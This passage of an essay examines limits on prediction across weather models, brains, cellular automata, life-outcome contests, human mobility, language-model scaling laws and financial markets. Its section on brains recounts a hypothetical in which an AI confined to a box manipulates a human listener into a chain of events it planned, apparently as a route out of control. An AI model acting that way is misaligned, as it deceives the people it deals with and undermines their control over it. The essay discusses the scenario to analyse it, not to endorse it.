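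The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger claim in 1969, that the forecast horizon can stay finite however small the starting error is. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storm systems, and small motions change faster than large ones. An error in the gusts soon spoils the forecast for a thundercloud, that error spoils the forecast for a larger cluster of storms, and so on up. If each step down in size takes less time than the one above it, the total time can be finite even with infinitely many steps. Researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, where more precision always extends the forecast horizon.

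A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose errors in features 1,000 km across take five days to spoil the forecast for features 2,000 km across, and each halving of the size cuts the time to 63% of what it was. The five days are only an illustration, while the 63% comes from a standard theory of turbulence in which the time is proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3. The longest possible horizon is then

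5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

| Size of the features with errors at the start | Days until 2,000 km features become unpredictable |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 km | 5.0 |
| 125 km | 11.4 |
| 8 km | 13.2 |
| 1 km | 13.4 |
| Vanishingly small | 13.5 |

A forecaster who already knows everything down to 1 km could predict about two hours further ahead with perfect knowledge of everything smaller. This result depends on features half the size taking only 63% as long to pass on their errors. If small features took as long as large ones, each halving of the smallest known size would add another five days, and the forecast range would grow without limit.

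So it matters whether the real atmosphere behaves like Lorenz's model. Vonich and Hakim cite several recent papers arguing that the model is a poor tool for estimating the actual limit, because it leaves out dissipation and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms. Lorenz acknowledged this criticism. More realistic models give somewhat longer horizons. One study found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Studies comparing pairs of runs from detailed models found that errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states extends skill to about 23 days, because the average drops details on which the forecasts disagree.

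### Testing the limit with AI weather models

Vonich and Hakim tested whether any starting state could produce a good forecast beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually extending the period.

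The adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, which is a 63% reduction in the typical error. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather for 61 starting times, and these forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in starting states.

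Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state, so the information set included the answer and these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They present the result as proof that skill can last much longer than two weeks from some starting states, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to find such states in real time.

The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the starting state. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Pangu-Weather improved most at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap exists because Pangu-Weather can use only some of the adjusted data, but much of GraphCast's improvement was probably specific to that model.

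A follow-up weakens the case for the month-long figure. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself for each of 36 forecasts. Changing 90,112 numbers in the model reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state did. Changing only 1,536 reduced it by 71%. If correcting the starting state and correcting the model fit the same weather about equally well, we can't infer from a good fit which one was wrong. Both corrections may work because small changes almost anywhere in a chaotic model can push it towards a known outcome.

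They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the correction seems to be real, though the models could share errors. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain their earlier result shows a longer limit for the atmosphere, because they can't tell where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

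Another objection is that AI weather models lack the effect that is supposed to limit forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Tobias Selz and George Craig that very small errors in such models grow slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. In physical models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models are still chaotic, but they lack the fast growth from small scales that Lorenz described. A long forecast horizon in an AI model therefore might not carry over to the real atmosphere.

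Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything at every step. Errors in its slow variables also grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The complete data contain at least as much information about the future as the partial data, so the network trained on everything must have failed to use some of that information.

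The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps remains skilful for 9.3 days, and its small errors grow slowly. The version that uses one-hour steps remains skilful for only 2.0 days, and its errors grow fast, resembling the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the artificial system, because the hourly version has to run 24 times as often, which lets more of its own errors build up, and it produces small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5.

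They also trained networks to reconstruct past weather from later conditions, which worked for up to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Backward prediction should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states, and running those processes in reverse makes tiny errors grow extremely fast. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

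Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that small-scale errors might affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case leaving them out does little harm to AI forecasts. This is possible, but their follow-up weakens the evidence for it. A real forecast that beat the two-week limit would be much better evidence, and none of these studies produced one. The best AI models are within a week of the ceiling if it is about 15 days, but only a third of the way there if it is closer to a month.

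The history of weather prediction also shows how easily people could mistake a theoretical limit on one method for a limit on the task. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years and often beat the best physical models. The old estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how the weather changes, which takes far less data.

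### Brains

Stories about superintelligence sometimes involve extremely precise predictions of people. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that the AI planned but no human could understand. If small disturbances in brains grow like errors in pinball, no intelligence could plan a long chain of this kind.

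Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically under some conditions and non-chaotically under others. It is harder to tell which behaviour dominates in a whole brain. AI Impacts looked at scales from single cells to whole societies and concluded that chaos is at least possible on almost all the scales relevant to human behaviour, though it found the answer less clear than it had hoped. Below the level of cells, thermal noise and quantum effects constantly produce tiny disturbances that any chaos at larger scales would amplify.

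We can't calculate a horizon for the brain as we did for pinball, because there is no agreed rate at which disturbances grow in a whole brain. If a disturbance in the pattern of nerve signals doubled every 20 milliseconds, it would grow a billionfold in 0.6 seconds, and the exact pattern would be unpredictable almost immediately. If disturbances usually died out, the pattern might stay predictable for much longer. Both kinds of behaviour occur in small networks, and we don't yet know which one describes a whole brain.

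Even a prediction horizon of half a second would apply only to the exact timing of nerve signals. Most people can predict that a friend will answer to her name, speak her native language tomorrow and object to having her car stolen. In a LessWrong discussion of *My current thoughts on the AI strategic landscape*, one participant argued that nothing prevents microscopic fluctuations from influencing relevant human behaviour. Another replied that brains invent things like quantum mechanics because they run algorithms suited to the task, and that chaos contributes nothing useful to any algorithm.

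These positions are compatible. A person can be reliable at arithmetic and still be unpredictable when choosing between two equally attractive desserts. Noise in the brain is most likely to matter when a decision is close, and some close decisions have large consequences. How much this unpredictability protects people against manipulation is a separate question, because a manipulator can watch how someone reacts and adjust.

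### Predictable averages of unpredictable parts

The air in a room is far more chaotic than a pinball machine. A molecule travels nearly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so by the pinball formula an error in its position grows almost 400-fold with each collision. If you knew its position to within 10⁻²⁰ of its diameter, you would still lose track of it after about eight collisions, or roughly a nanosecond. Yet the pressure of the air follows a simple law taught in school.

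This is because random deviations largely cancel out, as in the earlier example of 10,000 coin tosses. In a collection of N independent parts, the relative fluctuation of the average is about 1/√N. A litre of air contains roughly 3 × 10²² molecules, so its pressure fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred billion. Describing a system by a few aggregate quantities, such as pressure and temperature, is called coarse-graining. Coarse-graining changes the target of prediction, and the new target can have a much higher ceiling.

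Climate is similar. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models trained on coarse-grained output from detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the main climate statistics without representing the small-scale motions. In their review of complex systems, Xu and colleagues observe that we can sometimes work out the statistical relation between a stimulus and a response even when we can't predict the response to a single stimulus.

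Averages are less helpful when the parts move together. If a million people each toss a coin, close to 500,000 will get heads, but if they all copy the same toss, either none or all of them will. Averages also don't help predict a single event, such as which town a hurricane will hit in three weeks. And an average can change when conditions do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that simplified models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds to an outside push, which is the main thing people want to know about climate change.

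Even large shifts can have warning signs. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, describes how systems such as ecosystems, and brains close to an epileptic seizure, recover more slowly from small shocks and fluctuate more strongly as they approach a sudden change. He says these signals show that a shift is becoming likely, but not when it will come. A doctor who knows that a patient is at risk of a seizure can act on that without knowing when it will happen.

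Chaotic systems can have predictable averages, which weakens the argument that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan, which they obviously can, so chaos can't make planning impossible in general. This objection doesn't rule out narrower limits, such as the limit on predicting a pinball's twenty-third bounce.

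### Systems with no shortcut

A system can also be hard to predict even when the forecaster knows its starting state exactly, though some systems have shortcuts. In one cellular automaton, each cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. The patterns look intricate, but after 1,024 steps a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. So we can jump ahead 1,024 steps with a single comparison per cell.

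Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems have no such shortcut, and he called this computational irreducibility. His examples include rule 110, another cellular automaton. On his account, the only way to find out what such a system will do is to work through every step. If there is no better method to discover, more intelligence doesn't help, although a faster computer does.

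Irreducibility would be a serious obstacle to predicting the real world in complete detail. A simulation of every molecule in a storm would need an enormous computer, and it would have to run faster than the storm to be useful. But weather forecasters' models already run faster than storms because they leave out nearly all the molecular detail.

Sornette uses the gas law to make this reply to Wolfram, and cites 2006 work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on coarse-graining cellular automata. They group the cells into blocks, replace each block with a single summary cell, and look for a rule that predicts the summary cells directly. If the method works, running the new rule on the summaries gives the same result as running the original system in full and summarising at the end, so there may be a shortcut for predicting the summary even when there is none for the detail.

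Sornette goes too far in concluding that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are as hard as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general method can answer. A summary can also be predictable because it throws away everything of interest. If we replace every block with a white cell, we can forecast the result perfectly forever but learn nothing. Coarse-graining shows that unpredictable detail doesn't rule out useful predictions, but we have to check whether a good summary exists for each target.

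### Predictors inside the world they predict

Laplace imagined an intelligence that viewed the universe as if from outside. David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation, proved that no device inside a universe can correctly predict everything about it. The result holds even if the universe is deterministic and the device has unlimited memory and computing power.

A simple version needs two machines, each with a lamp. Machine A must light its lamp if and only if it predicts that B's lamp will be lit. Machine B must light its lamp if and only if it predicts that A's lamp will be dark. If both predictions were correct, the lamps would have to be in the same state and in opposite states. That is impossible, so at least one machine must be wrong, however intelligent both are.

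This rules out Laplace's demon as a physical machine, but it has little bearing on most practical forecasts. Each device must fail on some question, but that question may be as contrived as the one about the lamps, and the result doesn't limit how well machine A could predict tomorrow's rain.

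## Estimating a ceiling from data on people and their products

We have no equations of motion for teenagers or pop songs, so we can't calculate a prediction horizon for them as we did for pinball. Researchers have to estimate their predictability from data. They can run the same situation several times and see how much the results differ, hold a contest between forecasters, measure the entropy of past behaviour, or extrapolate how much predictions improve with more data. These methods err in different directions, and a contest can't give a ceiling at all.

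### Repeating the same start

If two runs of a process start the same way and end differently, nothing the starts had in common could have predicted the difference. History normally runs only once, so we can't observe how a hit song would have done with other early listeners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running several copies of an artificial music market, Music Lab, in parallel.

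In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers assigned each of them at random to one of eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting at zero. The eight worlds had the same songs and drew on the same pool of people, so they differed only in who happened to join and in what order, and in how people followed each other.

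Different songs became popular in different worlds. The best songs, judged by their downloads in the group that couldn't see other people's choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group, so chance differences in who took part don't fully explain the variation. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second ranked them by downloads, which made other people's choices more prominent, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

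Repeated runs give a ceiling on R²:

R² ceiling = 1 − (average variance between runs with the same start) / (total variance)

Suppose the market shares of all songs in all worlds have a variance of 10, and the variance of a single song's share between worlds averages 4. A forecaster who knows only what the worlds had in common can then reach an R² of at most 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Studies of identical twins use similar logic to estimate heritability.

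This method gives an upper bound on the signal only for a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the shared starting conditions. The experiment doesn't support the stronger conclusion Salganik and colleagues draw, that markets like this one have inherent limits on predictability "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds contained different people who arrived in a different order, so a forecaster who knew each person's taste and when they would arrive might have predicted the charts better. One who waited for the first hundred downloads probably could have too.

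The ceiling may also be different outside the laboratory. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is much stronger in the real music business, where marketing and reviews add to it. Stronger influence would lower the ceiling. But a forecaster there can also find out which songs have large marketing budgets, which would raise it.

### Letting many teams compete

Nobody can rerun a childhood eight times, but an organiser can ask many teams to predict the same outcomes from the same data, then score them on cases whose outcomes they haven't seen. One team may do badly because of its method, but that explanation is less plausible when hundreds of researchers do badly.

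*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the best-known contest of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and "grit", the family's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received the outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

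None of the 160 teams with valid entries predicted any outcome accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%. The best entries did only somewhat better than a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the child's birth, and the outcome itself or a close proxy when the child was nine. The regression beat many of the entries.

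The contest's best score for predicting a child's grades at fifteen, about 0.2, is only a lower bound on the signal in the data, as with DelSole's result on forecasting records. It doesn't set a ceiling, because the data may also contain signal that no team found.

Even this lower bound holds only if the test is fair. If organisers pick the best of 160 entries by its score on the test cases and then report that same score, they overstate the winning entry's accuracy, because its score was probably helped a little by luck. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it was small.

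Their strongest evidence that better methods wouldn't help much is that the teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. The size of the error also depended much more on the family than on the technique. One more standard machine-learning method would probably do no better. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so they may all have missed the same patterns. In the rule 30 experiment described earlier, the neural networks found no pattern, although a short program could have predicted every cell.

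A low R² can also hide useful knowledge about rare events. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. Knowing which group each family belongs to gives an R² of only 0.03, because most families in both groups keep their homes. A charity with limited funds would still want to know which families had five times the risk.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict by using the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, from household income to whether the child had taken honours courses. The team trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and tested it on another so that the selection would not inflate its score. Some outcomes were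 much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than a very simple one.

These results are provisional, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families and are saving the rest for a final check. Each of their models also used at most 50 of more than 15,000 available variables, chosen by how strongly each variable on its own was related to the outcome. The models could therefore miss a signal spread thinly over hundreds of variables, or one that appears only when two variables are combined.

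### Why the predictions failed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were much higher or lower than the best algorithm had predicted.

They divide the error into two parts, much as we divided log loss earlier. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average outcome for those children.

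The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. Some causes arose only after age nine, when the data stopped. A girl called Bella began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Other causes existed earlier, but nobody recorded them. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning, and grandparents whose address let her attend a better school. Her average grade was 3.75, while the algorithm had predicted 3.04. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. At age nine, Hennessey said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In her interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The algorithm had predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25.

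Learning error is large because there are so many variables and so few children. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and let only pairs interact, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error by giving the algorithm more accidental patterns to find.

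We can't tell from the interviews how large each part is. People can usually think of a reason for bad grades once they know about them, and plenty of children lose a parent without dropping out. To limit hindsight, the researchers didn't tell the main interviewer what grades a child had received. They found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

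Irreducible error in this sense is irreducible only for a fixed set of variables. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, therefore separate it from the randomness that would remain with perfect data and a perfect model. They argue that nobody can know whether only this randomness remains, because nobody knows what data will become available or how powerful algorithms will become. Until recently, for example, researchers couldn't collect epigenetic data (on chemical marks that affect how genes work) on a useful scale.

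This is right about contests, but too strong as a general claim. Repeating a process can show that there is a ceiling on how accurately a forecaster with certain information can predict it, without anyone building the best possible forecaster.

### Population registers and language models

The obvious response to the Fragile Families results is to collect far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that did this. Using data up to the end of 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers recording the income, education, housing and family networks of about six million people.

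The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the percentage of the model's picks who had a child and the percentage it picked out of everyone who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Registers | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few demographic variables | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions only | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | no comparable entry |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
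| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. Its huge sample helped, since its score fell to 0.50 when it was trained on a sample as small as the survey's. But the survey's question about whether and when people wanted children was more useful than millions of extra records.

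The two columns aren't directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and a higher base rate makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's lead shrank to 0.04 (0.63 against 0.59), which is within the margin of error. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

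They also gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, which raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people with both kinds of data. Each source therefore held some signal that the other lacked, and the best score from the survey data alone was not a ceiling on predictability.

Language models did no better than older methods. One team wrote out people's life histories as text and fine-tuned a large language model on them. Another trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on sequences of life events. Both scored 0.57, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. But the register contest ended in October 2024 and each team could submit only once, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

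In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) have since adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to data from long-running surveys. They hope that what the model learned from general text will make up for the small number of people in most surveys. This could reduce learning error, because a model already trained on text about how careers and marriages tend to go has less to learn from each survey, but it couldn't have predicted the death of Bella's father.

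### Separating a poor model from missing signal

When forecasters in a contest fail, we can't tell from the results alone whether their models were poor or the data lacked the information they needed. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate these explanations for posts on Twitter. They tried to predict how many times users would share a post, using only information available before it went out. Their data covered 852 million posts with links from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

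The content of a post gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of shares raised the R² to 0.42, or to 0.48 for posts with complete data. All the other variables together added almost nothing. An earlier study with fewer variables had reached only about 0.34, which would have been too low an estimate of the ceiling.

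Martin and colleagues suggest that the models stopped improving because much of the remaining variation is chance. This is possible, but the same plateau would appear if the extra variables mostly repeated information already in the user's past success. Their second experiment avoids this problem by using an artificial network in which they knew everything that could be known.

The network had 7 million users, with follower numbers that resembled Twitter's. Users who received a post passed it on to each of their neighbours with a fixed probability. The quality of a post was the average number of new users that each user passed it to. Martin and colleagues chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality. As in the Music Lab, they repeated the same conditions in separate worlds, but they ran each combination 1,000 times instead of eight, which made 8 billion simulations.

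When all posts had the same quality, a forecaster who knew the starting user reached an R² of up to 0.93 at realistic levels of sharing. When quality varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every post's exact quality. Martin and colleagues think this is because better posts lead to larger and more variable cascades, which are harder to predict. Mistakes about quality lowered the ceiling further. In a network where posts had a quality of 0.3, increasing the forecaster's typical error from 20% to 30% reduced the R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

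They conclude that realistic ceilings are not far above the 0.48 they achieved. I think the simulation supports this less than it seems to, because they built the randomness in themselves. Their simulated users in effect toss a weighted coin to decide whether to share a post. Real users have interests, moods and schedules, and someone with enough data might predict some of their decisions. The simulation gives a ceiling for a forecaster who knows who posted and how good the post is, assuming everything else is luck, but it doesn't show that this assumption holds in the real world.

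The ceiling also applies only to forecasts made in advance. Forecasters can do much better once they have seen the first shares of a post, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. Martin and colleagues exclude such forecasts because they don't tell anyone how to make a successful film.

The ceiling in the births contest comes from a similar simulation, but its randomness is based on medical research. Sivak and colleagues assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once and kept trying. Chance then determined when a couple conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Some couples who didn't want children also had them by chance, through contraceptive failure. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions reached an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on whether contraceptive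 failure caused 1% or 17% of births.

The best real entries scored 0.59 and 0.76, so luck in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their errors. The ceiling for the registers also assumes knowledge of people's intentions, which the registers don't contain, so part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.88 comes from missing information rather than poor modelling.

This simulated ceiling is too low if medical tests could predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck. It is too high if people often change their minds, separate or put off trying, because the simulation leaves these out. Sivak and colleagues think it is more likely to be too high.

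### Estimating the entropy of movement

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) used three months of location records from about 50,000 mobile phone users to estimate a ceiling without building a forecaster. It found that an ideal algorithm could predict a user's location in the next hour up to 93% of the time.

They first estimated each user's entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next location for someone who knows all the previous ones. They then used Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to convert that rate into a maximum prediction accuracy.

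To see how the inequality works, suppose the best possible guess is right with probability Π, and the user has N possible locations. We can divide the uncertainty about the next location into two parts. One is whether the guess is right, which has the same entropy, H(Π), as a coin that lands heads with probability Π. The other arises only when the guess is wrong, with probability 1 − Π, and concerns which of the remaining N − 1 locations is the true one. It is at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The entropy rate S therefore can't exceed the sum of the two parts, and the highest possible accuracy is the Π that makes them equal:

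S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For a user with 64 locations and an entropy rate of 0.8 bits, this gives 93%. (*Real Entropy Can Also Predict Daily Voice Traffic for Wireless Network Users* (2020), which applies the same formula to phone traffic, states that higher entropy goes with higher predictability. It is the other way round.)

If we know the exact entropy rate, Fano's inequality gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be far too high. It assumes that when the best guess is wrong, all the other locations are equally likely. Suppose that at any moment only two of the 64 locations are plausible, with probabilities of 76% and 24%. The entropy is again about 0.8 bits and the formula still gives 93%, but the best possible forecaster is right only 76% of the time.

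In practice we have to estimate the entropy rate, and errors can make the bound too low. Song and colleagues estimated it using data compression. A record of someone's movements that repeats itself compresses well, and for an infinitely long record the compressed length per step would equal the entropy rate. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the estimate approaches the true value very slowly as the record gets longer. In a short record, many patterns haven't had time to repeat, so the estimate is too high. If the true entropy rate is 0.8 bits but the estimate is 1.2, the calculated ceiling for our user with 64 locations drops from 93% to about 89%, and a good algorithm could exceed it.

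As in the contests, a pattern that the compression program fails to find may still be there.

*On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the usual estimates ignore connections between distant parts of a person's record. For example, a three-month record can't reveal that someone visits her parents every Christmas. The paper's weaker objection is that Fano's inequality assumes a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the inequality holds for any two related quantities.

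These errors matter because ceilings are commonly used to decide when to stop improving an algorithm. Xu and colleagues advise researchers to stop once its accuracy is close to the estimated limit. If that limit is too low, they will stop too early, and if it is too high, they may spend years looking for signal that doesn't exist.

The 93% also depends heavily on how finely we divide time and space. If someone changes location every eight hours on average, we can guess that she will be in the same place ten minutes from now and be right 98% of the time. The same guess for one hour ahead is right about 88% of the time, but it is never right when we have to predict where she will go when she next leaves. Larger areas also make prediction easier, because fewer trips cross a boundary.

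Using location data from 604 people in a Copenhagen study, Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard showed in 2017 that limits on predictability above 90% mostly reflect people staying where they are. For predicting the next place a person would visit, the limit fell to about 71%. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021), the limit for the next visit clusters around 50% in one of three datasets. All these figures assume that the forecaster sees only the person's own past movements and not, for example, her calendar.

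### Extrapolating learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's performance improves as it gets more data. If the curve flattens, we can try to estimate the level it is approaching. In the births contest, the best register model improved only slightly once it was trained on more than about 100,000 people, although millions were available. The survey model's gains slowed after about 1,000 people. Data on more people, with the same variables, would therefore probably not help these models much.

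Language models have provided some of the most detailed learning curves. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the average log loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. As the model and its training data grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. E is therefore an estimate of the irreducible uncertainty about the next token.

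Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 in units of natural logarithms, which is 2.44 bits per token. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a plot in the original paper, repeated the fit and got 1.82, or 2.62 bits. Headroom is the distance between E and the loss of existing models, so a small change in E can change it a lot. For Chinchilla, the large model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, the new fit reduces headroom by about a third.

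An example shows why E is hard to estimate. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, then 2.50 with ten times as much data, and 2.25 with a hundred times as much. The second improvement is half the first, and if each further tenfold increase halves the improvement again, the loss should approach 2.00. If the last measurement had been 2.27 instead, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 2.07, and if it had been 2.23, about 1.91. An error of 0.02 in the last measurement therefore moves the estimated limit by about four times as much.

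Extrapolation doesn't give a guaranteed bound in either direction. Every loss that a model achieves on new text is, on average, at or above the true entropy. If the formula stays accurate forever, E is also at or above the entropy, which gives another lower bound on the signal. But if progress slows sooner than the formula predicts, E is too low and makes the text look more predictable than it is.

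The fitted curve also applies only to one kind of model with one kind of input. A model given a whole book has more information about the next word than one given only the last few pages, so its limit may be lower. A new method can have a similar effect, as in the rule 54 experiment, where the network that worked step by step suddenly overtook the direct one. Yan and Rahal expect learning curves to shift when researchers measure things better, and a curve fitted before such a shift can't be used to predict it.

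Even if we knew E exactly, we would not know how capable a language model could become. Much of the remaining uncertainty in text comes from unimportant choices, such as whether the author writes "big" or "large". Most tokens in a mathematics textbook are routine, so a model that learned to find the decisive step in every proof might lower its average loss only slightly.

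## Estimating signal where rivals compete for it: markets, forecasting contests and games

Unlike the weather, a share price changes when people act on forecasts of it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and an analyst works out that next week's results will lift them to $110. She buys, and so do others who reach the same conclusion, until the price is $110. Someone who works this out a day later has an equally accurate forecast but earns nothing from it, because the price is already $110.

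An agent with rivals gains only to the extent that its forecasts are better than theirs. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time has an average log loss of 0.47 bits per toss. If the other bettors set odds as though the coin were fair, the advantage over them is 0.53 bits per toss. If they put heads at 80%, the advantage is 0.05 bits, and if they also know the bias, it is zero. The coin is equally predictable in all three cases. An estimate of the signal in a market could therefore mean either how predictable the outcome is or how much of that predictability is not already reflected in the prices.

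### Why prices can't reflect everything

Competition can't remove all of the signal if finding it costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue that if prices reflected everything anyone could find out, investors could learn it from the prices for free, and nobody who paid for research would recover the cost. Everyone would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect what it would have found. In their model, the market settles at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and informed traders earn enough from the rest to pay for their research.

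Suppose a pricing error is worth $10 million a year, split equally among the firms that find it, and finding it costs each firm $1 million a year. With five firms, each collects $2 million, so more join. With ten, each only covers its costs, so no more firms have a reason to join. An error worth $500,000 a year survives, because even a single firm collecting all of it would lose money on the research.

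On this account, the signal left in prices depends on what it costs people to find it. A superintelligence that could do the same research for $1,000 would profit from thousands of small errors that human firms sensibly ignore. If its rivals had similar systems, they would compete until the remaining errors were worth only about $1,000 each. Its profits would therefore depend on how far ahead of people it was and how long it stayed ahead of other AI systems.

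### Three attempts to size the prize

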